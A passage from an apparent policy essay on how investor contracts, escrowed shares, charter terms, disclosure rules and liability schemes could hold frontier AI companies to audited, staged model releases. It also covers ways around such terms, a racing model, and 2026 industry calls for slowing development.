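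The legal power to enforce the terms may not be enough. In November 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit board fired Sam Altman, which it had the legal right to do. Nearly all of the company's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and the board reinstated him within days. The Harvard Law Review chapter attributes this kind of pressure to "superstakeholders", such as employees and suppliers with a large stake in the company's future profits. Escrow has an advantage because the shares stay where they are unless somebody acts. A guardian who only has to leave them there is more likely to hold out than one who has to go to court while staff are threatening to resign.

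### What directors may decide

OpenAI and Anthropic chose unusual legal forms partly because they feared that the directors of an ordinary corporation couldn't put safety ahead of profit. Weiss thinks this fear is largely overstated. On the prevailing view of Delaware law, directors must serve the shareholders' interests, but they can protect other people if they believe doing so will pay off in the long run. Under the business judgment rule, courts rarely second-guess directors who are informed and have no conflict of interest. To win a challenge, a shareholder would have to show that the directors acted in bad faith or that their decision was completely irrational.

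In the hypothetical case, waiting pays off for the owners only if an incident would cost the company more than $75 billion. No board could know that cost in advance. Directors who honestly expected it to exceed that amount could conclude that waiting was good for shareholders too, and a court would almost certainly not overturn their decision.

Directors' discretion has limits. In 2010 a Delaware judge ruled against Craigslist directors who had openly defended a measure as a way to protect the site's public-service culture rather than its value to shareholders. Weiss also notes that directors who are about to sell a company for cash generally can't favor other people's interests over the price. Investors can agree in advance not to sue over specific decisions, but this doesn't protect directors who deliberately sacrifice shareholders' money. So Weiss is right about most safety delays, but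 a board that recorded in its minutes that waiting would make shareholders poorer would have a much weaker legal defense.

Directors of a public benefit corporation have more freedom. They must consider shareholders' returns, the public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. Under Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*, a decision satisfies this duty if the directors were informed and disinterested, and if a person of ordinary, sound judgment could have approved it. Owning the company's stock doesn't by itself give a director a conflict of interest.

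But the directors owe no duty to the people whom the purpose is meant to help, so someone harmed by an AI system couldn't sue them for neglecting it. Only shareholders who together own at least 2% of the shares can sue. At a company listed on a national exchange, $2 million of stock is enough if that is less than 2%. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* gives Anthropic's expected valuation before listing as $1.5 trillion. 2% of that is $30 billion, whereas $2 million buys about 24,100 shares at the sale price of $83.

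Open Casebook points out that an ordinary corporation has no such minimum for suits that shareholders bring on the company's behalf. A safety organization with $2 million could buy the right to sue Anthropic's directors over the balance they struck, but it would probably lose under such a lenient test. Weiss cites critics of OpenAI's restructuring who knew of no case in which Delaware shareholders had sued to enforce a company's public purpose.

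A general duty to balance interests won't preserve a specific safety milestone, because directors' discretion also protects them when they waive one. A board that drops an audit condition to keep up with a rival can say that it weighed the risks and that the company had to stay competitive to do any good.

Three changes to the charter would help:

- It can flatly prohibit an uncertified release. Directors have no discretion to violate the charter.
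- It can require regular certification by a third party, which Delaware's law on public benefit corporations expressly permits.
- It can state that a failure to balance the three interests counts as disloyalty. By default it doesn't, unless a director has a conflict of interest.

Shareholders can still amend these provisions or drop the public purpose. Delaware once required a two-thirds vote to drop it. The contents page in Justia's *Public Benefit Corporations* (2017) lists a section on special votes for such changes, but the current law has no such section. A company that wants a higher threshold has to write it into its charter, and can then lower it only by the same higher vote.

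Even if the promise is in a contract, the company might choose to break it. Weiss notes that directors' duties may sometimes push them toward an "efficient breach", where paying damages costs less than keeping the contract. A guardian that lost no money from an early release might receive almost nothing in damages, so it needs the right to ask a court to stop the release. To give it time to do so, the company should have to give the guardian at least 10 working days' notice before each stage, because no court can recall a model once people have downloaded it.

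### Why a condition is safer than a fine

American courts don't enforce penalties for breaking a contract. The parties can fix the damages in advance, but the sum has to be a reasonable estimate of a loss that is hard to measure. A safety fine is unusually likely to fail this test, because releasing a model early mostly harms people outside the contract. The investor may profit from the release, so a $500 million fine can't be an estimate of the investor's loss.

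A drafter can reduce this risk by making the certificate a condition of earning the money. In January 2024 Delaware's Supreme Court let the financial firm Cantor Fitzgerald withhold deferred payments from former partners who had joined competitors. The partners had accepted not competing as a condition of payment, and the court treated competing as a failure to meet that condition rather than a breach that called for damages. That December it applied the same approach to stock awards at LKQ, a car parts company. Both cases concerned people who left for competitors, and a judge might be less tolerant if an investor lost shares it had already paid for. A profit cap that rises when the company meets a safety milestone, or preferred stock that then converts into more shares, should be safer than a fine for the same amount.

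English law may be more favorable. Since 2015, English courts have asked whether a payment is out of all proportion to a party's legitimate interest in having the promise kept, and preventing a disaster could well be such an interest. The parties could choose English law for the contract, though Delaware law would still govern the charter.

### After a company lists its shares

A listed American company generally has four business days to announce that it has signed, substantially changed or ended an important contract outside its ordinary business. This requirement might not reveal a waiver. For a company worth $1.5 trillion, $500 million is about 0.03% of its value, so its lawyers could reasonably decide that the change was too small to announce.

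Securities fraud law has a similar gap. Rule 10b-5 bans false statements and half-truths that mislead investors, but the US Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that silence alone doesn't violate that ban. A company that secretly dropped its audit condition could be liable if it had advertised the condition, but might not be if it had never mentioned it. Only the government and people who bought or sold the shares could sue, and those investors' claims would be about the price they paid or received. The contract should therefore require the company to publish the condition at signing and announce every waiver within two days, with the reason and the names of those who approved it. A public benefit corporation could also list its waivers in the report on its purpose that it must give shareholders at least every two years. Its charter can require that report to be annual and public.

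Public disclosure also protects the board. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes its public purpose and special share classes on the first page. Someone who bought shares after reading it would have trouble claiming that a delay for safety surprised them.

Adding a forfeiture term to shares that the public already owns would reduce the rights of that class, so a majority of the class's outstanding shares would have to approve it. Unvoted shares count against the change, so if the holders of 70% of the shares vote, about 71% of those votes must be in favor. Anthropic's co-founders control 50.1% of the general vote but own only about 22% of the Class A shares, so they couldn't impose the term on their own.

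Mistakes about these votes can force companies to go to court. The law firm Troutman (2023) describes a Delaware ruling that a company's Class A shareholders should have had a separate vote on two changes to its stock. Many other companies had skipped similar votes, and some had to ask the court to confirm that their shares were valid.

A listed company can also increase the number of authorized shares more easily than it can make other changes, since it usually needs only more votes for than against. New shares would dilute a guardian whose power depended on holding, say, 5% of the votes. Anthropic's founders avoided this problem with a share that always carries 50.1% of the votes. A guardian's share should likewise carry a fixed veto.

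### Ways around the terms

The parties can also leave the contract unchanged and arrange their business so that it no longer applies. Unilever did something like this to the Ben & Jerry's board by transferring the right to sell the ice cream. An AI company could license an unaudited model to a cloud partner and truthfully say that it hadn't released the model itself. It could also move the model to a subsidiary. Making the subsidiary a public benefit corporation wouldn't help much, because its parent would own all the shares and nobody else could sue over its purpose. *Social Mission Impossible* (2024) argues that a parent with different motives can undermine such a subsidiary's mission.

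A large investor may be able to bypass the terms by hiring the company's staff and licensing its technology. Weiss reports that technology companies have done this with struggling AI startups since 2024, and that the license fees have paid back the startups' investors. Amazon reportedly did it with Adept, Google with Character.AI and Microsoft with Inflection. If a safety contract covered only the startup's shares and models, the technology company could release the next model without an audit and the investors would still get their money. A contract can cover the payments investors receive from such deals and bind any investor that signed it, but it can't simply forbid employees to leave, since California generally doesn't enforce agreements that stop people from working for a competitor.

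Investors can also hedge. An investor who can't sell its shares can bet against the same number of them, so that it doesn't lose money if the price falls. This gets around a limit on selling but not a forfeiture, because the investor still loses the shares. To get around a forfeiture, the investor could borrow $400 million against $500 million of escrowed shares, on terms that let the lender claim only the shares if the investor doesn't repay. After a forfeiture, the investor would keep the cash. A lender who understood the contract would charge a lot for such a loan or refuse it, but the contract shouldn't rely on that.

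Supply contracts are probably the easiest way around a forfeiture. On a commitment the size of Anthropic's $110 billion with Amazon, a price increase of less than half a percent would repay the whole $500 million, and an outsider would never notice it among the ordinary changes to a computing bill.

| Bypass | Clause |
|---|---|
| An affiliate or partner releases the model | "A release by anyone who obtained the Model from the Company, directly or through others, is a release by the Company." |
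| The company licenses or sells the model | "The Company may transfer the Model only to a party that has accepted these terms and that the Guardian can sue." |
| An investor hires the team | "If the Investor or its affiliates hire a fifth of the Company's researchers within 12 months, these terms apply to the next model those researchers build. The trustee holds any related license fee due to investors until that model passes." |
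| An investor hedges | "The Investor and its affiliates may not pledge, lend, insure or bet against the Shares, and must confirm this to the trustee every quarter." |
| An investor recovers its loss through supply contracts | "For three years after a forfeiture, an accountant whom the trustee appoints will review the Investor's contracts with the Company. The Investor must pay the Foundation any benefit above market terms." |

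The last clause will be the hardest to enforce, because few contracts for tens of billions of dollars of computing are similar enough to establish a market price. The accountant could instead compare the contract before and after the forfeiture and ask the company to justify any change in the investor's favor. The hiring clause also has a gap, because it doesn't bind a rival that never invested in the company.

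### A test for an expensive year

Suppose that in the third year of the contract a rival releases a better model, the auditor's verdict is still "inconclusive", and each month of delay costs the company $1 billion. A drafter can put these questions to any proposed term:

1. Who has to sign a waiver, and does at least one of them gain nothing from the release?
2. Could the company replace that person, stop paying their expenses or offer them a donation before the year is over?
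3. Are the shares or money already with a trustee who will ignore a joint instruction from the company and the investor?
4. Will the guardian hear about the release early enough to get a court order, and does it have money for lawyers? A $5 million legal fund is cheap compared with the sums at stake.
5. Does the term survive a merger, a move to a subsidiary and a license to a partner?
6. Does the investor still lose money after counting its loans, its bets against the shares and its sales to the company?
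7. Would the public learn of a waiver within days, even if the company's lawyers considered it too small to report?
8. Can the company afford to comply? If another six months would bankrupt it, the guardian will come under enormous pressure to give in, and a judge may be reluctant to order the delay. The contract should let the company keep earning revenue from the last stage the auditor approved, so that refusing a waiver doesn't mean closing the company.

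## Getting investors to accept, and coping with rivals that do not

The harder a safety condition is to waive, the more an investor will want in return for accepting it. Suppose an investor pays $10 billion for 10% of the hypothetical $100 billion company and agrees to forfeit $500 million of stock after a failed audit or an uncertified release. Without that condition, the investor would gain $220 million on average from an early release. With it, the company releases carefully, and the investor expects to lose $50 million to audits that fail the company by mistake. The condition costs the investor $270 million in total, which would justify a discount of about 2.7% on the shares.

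A company whose shares are in high demand could afford a 2.7% discount. Anthropic first offered its shares to the public at $70 to $78 each, according to MarketPulse's *Anthropic's IPO* (2026). The Straits Times' *Anthropic's IPO is about six times oversubscribed, say sources* (2026) reports that investors ordered about six times as many shares as the company was selling, and the final price was $83. That discount would have lowered the price to about $81, still above the original range. Real investors would probably ask for a larger discount because nobody has experience with these terms. A small developer with only one interested investor would have much less room to bargain.

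### Who has a reason to sign

An investor may accept a smaller discount if the condition also prevents losses. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that it might discover a model's abilities only after deployment and have to withdraw or retrain it "at significant expense", according to The New Republic's *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*. A staged release could reveal such a problem while the model has 10,000 users instead of millions. But in the hypothetical case, avoiding accidents saves the owners much less than they gain by hurrying, so this benefit isn't enough without a payment or stricter liability.

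An audit might also help the company buy insurance, although insurers currently offer far too little cover for a catastrophe at any price. Customers may respond to an audit sooner than insurers do. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive argues that responsible practices attract customers and recruits, and that rivals then copy those practices. He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which practice persuaded them to join Anthropic. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz likes this idea but suspects that some candidates praise a practice because they want to fit in at Anthropic. Amodei is also describing his own company's success, so his account is weak evidence that an audit condition would attract staff elsewhere.

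An investor's decision to sign can also be evidence to other investors that the company is careful. With $500 million at risk, the investor expects to lose $50 million if the company is careful and $350 million if it is careless. If signing raised the value of the investor's $10 billion stake by 1%, or $100 million, it would be worthwhile only at a careful company. A published safety policy is much weaker evidence because a careless company can publish one too.

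Large funds that own a little of everything may be the most natural signatories. Suppose a fund owns 1% of the hypothetical company and 1% of most other businesses. It gains $22 million on average from the early release. If half of the $8 billion in expected harm to outsiders falls on those other businesses, the fund loses $40 million, so it would rather wait even without a payment. It would also prefer to wait in any other case where those businesses bear more than about 28% of the harm. The fund also loses less when customers switch to a rival, because it probably owns shares in the rival.

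Index funds have recently become natural buyers of Anthropic's shares, and MarketPulse cites a Reuters estimate that they and similar investors could buy about $19 billion worth. But the value of a fund's portfolio doesn't reflect most deaths or injuries, and its managers may worry more about this year's performance than about a rare disaster. At Anthropic, the funds would also need the support of the founders, who control the general vote.

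An investor with a single large stake could lose more from a delay. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that models less than six months old brought in more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the latest quarter. A six-month delay wouldn't eliminate all of that revenue, since some customers would keep using older models, but others could leave for a rival. Staff with shares would also lose money, and a competitor with faster releases might hire some of them.

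Anthropic's bonds are rated BB+, one notch below investment grade, and its junior debt recently yielded about 8.5%, according to Zvi Mowshowitz. Lenders might charge a lower rate on debt tied to safety milestones if an audit made an expensive accident less likely, or a higher rate if a delay threatened the revenue that pays the interest. No company has yet borrowed on such terms, so nobody has measured which effect is larger.

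### When restraint only changes the leader

If a careful company waits and a careless one takes its customers, the public may be no safer. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modeled this problem as a race between several teams to build a powerful AI. Each team has a level of skill and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus safety finishes first. Its AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

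A team's payoff is 1 if it succeeds, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival succeeds, where e stands for "enmity". At e = 0 a team doesn't mind which team succeeds, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose the leader's skill exceeds its closest rival's by Δ, and both know it. If the rival lets the leader win, its expected payoff is (1 − e)s. To overtake, it must choose a safety level just below s − Δ, which is also roughly its expected payoff. The rival lets the leader win as long as (1 − e)s ≥ s − Δ, or

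s ≤ Δ / e.

The leader can be more careful if its lead is large or its rival is less hostile. The following table uses a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 0.5, which gives a limit of 0.6.

| Leader's safety level | Rival's payoff from letting it win | Rival's payoff from overtaking | Winner | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.10 | Leader | 60% |
| 0.55 | 0.275 | 0.25 | Leader | 45% |
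| 0.7 | 0.35 | 0.40 | Rival | 60% |
| 0.8, and the rival must match it | 0.40 | Can't overtake | Leader | 20% |

A contract that raises the leader's safety level from 0.4 to 0.55 reduces the risk of disaster. One that requires 0.7 lets the rival win with a safety level of about 0.4, which returns the risk to 60%. In the model, the leader would choose 0.6 without any contract, because it bears the full harm of a disaster. Real owners don't bear all of that harm, so they may choose a lower level, and a safety payment can make up the difference.

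A contract can also help when the company that signs it is behind. If it required the follower to keep its safety level at 0.5 or above, the leader could raise its own to almost 0.8 without being overtaken. Under Anthropic's policy since February 2026, the company would pause only if it leads the field and the risk of catastrophe is material, according to the newsletter Memorandum. That condition makes sense for deciding whether to pause, but it leaves out the benefit of a follower promising to maintain a minimum level of safety.

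Leads in AI appear to be short. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports Amodei's view that only a few months usually separate the American companies, and that Chinese models usually trail theirs by a year or less. A company could probably keep its lead through a six-week delay, but often not through a six-month one. A staged release threatens that lead less than a halt in training does, because the company's researchers can keep working on the next model while the auditor examines the current one. The company mostly gives up revenue and experience with users.

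A drafter can use the model by making the strictest terms conditional on other companies accepting them too. For example, the second release stage could last 60 days, rising to 120 once companies with two-thirds of the industry's revenue had accepted equivalent terms. The first company to sign would then risk only a short delay.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found that teams take more risks when they know more about one another's capabilities. An auditor should therefore publish whether a model passed, but be careful about publishing scores that show exactly how far ahead the company is.

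### Calls for restraint in 2026

AI companies increasingly say they want to slow down together. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed their statement. In September, Amodei called for slower development, and the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI joined him, according to The Business Times' *Safer AI through more powerful models?*.

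On November 30 Anthropic and OpenAI published competing plans. OpenAI proposed that the companies agree on limits to how far AI may surpass people, and on safeguards they must demonstrate before going further. Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a law under which government agencies or licensed outsiders could block a model's training or release. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out that OpenAI didn't say who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the agreement.

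Anthropic and OpenAI both describe the problem in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its safety measures could make its models improve more slowly than those of less cautious rivals, according to Yeni Şafak. Mowshowitz concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic would accept outside evaluators on its own but would slow down only if the whole industry did. OpenAI said it had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September at a "real competitive cost", without knowing whether rivals followed comparable standards, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

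Anthropic then slowed down a little anyway. On November 30, Amodei announced that the company would postpone the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment (making models behave as people intend). Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to help build its successor. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

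### What investors' reactions show

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% that day, adding about $190 billion to its value. If investors couldn't tolerate any delay, the shares should have fallen, but nobody can separate the delay's effect from that of other events the same day. *Anthropic Aktie Prognose* (2026) lists the shares' addition to global MSCI indexes, which forces some funds to buy, along with speculation about strong November revenue and reports of an encryption discovery. *AI 개발속도 늦춰도 앤트로픽 16% 급등⋯뉴욕증시 동반 상승* (정, 2026) reports that other technology shares rose too, including Alphabet by 7.4%.

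The delay also cost shareholders little in the short run, because Anthropic postponed training a future model and kept selling its current ones. A contract that held back a finished model for six months while a rival released a better one would be much harder for them to accept.

The demand for Anthropic's shares shows even less about delay. The company devoted 93 pages of its prospectus to risks, including human extinction, and investors ordered six times the shares available. But refusing to buy wouldn't have protected anyone from extinction, so an investor who took the warning seriously could still have bought. Some may also have ordered more than they wanted because they expected to receive only a fraction of their order. Investors were also ordering shares with no safety condition at a price they liked, so their orders don't show what they would pay for shares with one.

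Investors became less enthusiastic in the autumn. Yeni Şafak reports that estimates of Anthropic's value fell from $2 trillion in mid-August to about $1.5 trillion before the sale, and attributes the decline to slower growth and falling prices for AI. A six-month delay would also slow growth, which could make it harder to persuade investors to accept one.

OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra comes closer to the delay a safety contract would require. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* reports that OpenAI held back a new model in September after it did poorly in safety evaluations. Reuters reported that OpenAI had planned to release the model in October and that its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said it fell short of the company's alignment standards. So a frontier AI company can hold back a nearly finished product without an investor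 contract requiring it to.

OpenAI isn't publicly traded, so there was no share price to show how investors felt about it. Investors also had few ways to object. Amazon, for instance, had paid the last of its $50 billion by the end of July, so it had no further payment to withhold. They waited only weeks for a replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in mid-November. They might have lost patience if that model had failed as well.

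### Agreements among investors, exchanges and lenders

The largest investors could agree to fund frontier AI companies only on audit terms. But American antitrust law bans agreements that unreasonably restrict competition, and investors who own stakes in several AI companies and make all of them delay may look like a cartel. In November 2024 Texas and ten other states sued BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, alleging that the three fund managers had used their shareholdings to reduce coal production. In 2025 a judge allowed most of the case to proceed.

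Investors would face less antitrust risk if they published a common audit standard and each decided separately whether to require it. They shouldn't agree on release dates or on boycotting companies that refuse. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) argues that genuine safety agreements between AI companies would probably be legal, because courts weigh their benefits against their harm to competition. It still recommends an explicit antitrust exemption, which only legislators can provide.

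A stock exchange could require an audit before a company lists its shares. Companies might then choose another exchange, so regulators would have to apply the rule to all exchanges, as they did with the recovery of executives' pay. The rule might also fail in court. In December 2024 a federal appeals court struck down a Nasdaq rule on disclosing board diversity because the rule had too little to do with the purposes of securities law. An audit rule should have a better chance if it aims to inform investors about financial risks, but it would then require companies to publish the results, not necessarily to pass. The rule also wouldn't cover OpenAI until the company lists its shares.

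Lenders have set common standards before. Since 2003, banks that follow the Equator Principles have assessed the environmental and social risks of large projects before financing them. But banks can leave, and four of the largest American ones did in 2024. A company with enough cash can also ignore its lenders. Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and unused credit at the end of September 2026, about twice the computing and infrastructure bills due over the following year. Lenders will have more influence later, because Anthropic's total commitments are about six times that amount.

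### Buyers, liability and an industry regulator

Governments could buy AI only from audited companies. US agencies already require outside security assessments for many cloud services. A company could have one version audited for the government while selling a riskier one to everyone else, but auditing the whole company would deal with that. It is harder to stop an agency that badly wants the best model from granting itself an exception, though one agency's exceptions would matter less if large private customers adopted the same requirement.

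In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Dean Ball proposes that governments authorize private bodies to certify AI companies that volunteer. A certified company would be protected from lawsuits over harm caused by customers who misuse its models. Several certifiers would compete, and Ball prefers that they examine whole companies rather than individual models, because models change too quickly. Certification would benefit investors by reducing the company's legal risk, without requiring special shares.

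The protection would be worth most to careless companies. If it saves the hypothetical company $5 billion after an accident, it is worth $50 million on average when the chance of an accident is 1%, but $250 million when the chance is 5%. Careless companies would therefore look hardest for a lenient certifier. Ball includes safeguards against such a race to the bottom, and his protection covers only harm that involves a customer's misuse. Amodei rejects the exchange and argues that complying with AI regulation should not protect a company from liability. The California safety certificate protected Southern California Edison after a deadly fire, which is a good reason to side with Amodei unless the certifier is very strict.

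Friedman proposes increasing liability. If an AI company caused a catastrophe and couldn't pay for all the damage, the other frontier companies would have to cover the rest. Suppose a company worth $100 billion causes $300 billion of damage, leaving four rivals to pay $50 billion each. A rushed release that raised the chance of this accident by one percentage point would raise each rival's expected costs by $500 million. The rivals would therefore have a strong reason to insist on an audit of the company and to share safety tools they would otherwise keep to themselves.

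Companies might become less careful if they expected rivals to pay for the damage they cause. Friedman's main answer is that rivals would pay only after the responsible company had exhausted its own resources, so its shareholders would lose at least as much as they do now. He also points out that the public already pays for damage the company can't cover. His formula for dividing the cost among rivals is less convincing. It would estimate each company's risk from figures such as its computing power, model size and revenue, which mostly measure company size. A company that invested heavily in safety without shrinking might not pay any less, so the formula should include audit results.

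An industry regulator could write those audit rules. Mark, a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes one modeled on FINRA, which supervises American stockbrokers under the oversight of a government agency. Each AI company would have a seat on the board alongside independent directors approved by the agency, and companies would lend technical staff to the committees that write the rules. The companies might well write rules that suit themselves, but Mark replies that they already influence AI policy through opaque lobbying and that a formal process would at least give outsiders a role. However, FINRA can discipline brokers because most of them have to join, whereas companies could leave a voluntary AI regulator when its rules became expensive.

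### Why not simply pass a law?

A law could require the audit directly. It would bind companies that would never sign a safety contract, and nobody would have to pay their investors to comply. It could give people an AI accident might harm some protection that doesn't depend on an investor's bargaining power. Amodei says nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution. The race model's results support his view, since risk fell most when the rival had to meet the same standard.

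Some critics suspect his motives. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* argues that heavy regulation would entrench Anthropic and hurt its competitors. Legislators could reduce that risk by exempting small developers, but private contracts carry at least as much risk because rich companies can more easily afford audits.

The better argument for contracts is that they can start sooner. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the *Lord of the Rings* character who takes a day to say hello. Illinois won't require its first audits until 2028, but an investor and a company could sign terms in January 2027 covering a model released that spring. They could also settle matters a general law would probably leave alone, such as which users get early access, how much money to reserve for repairs, and what a particular investor earns if the company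 waits.

A contract doesn't bind rivals that haven't signed it, so investors should support a law as well. To avoid paying for two audits, they can let the audit required by law replace the one in the contract if the contract's auditor confirms that the legal audit is at least as demanding. The forfeiture should stay in force even then, because a legal duty to hire an auditor doesn't remove the owners' gain from releasing early.
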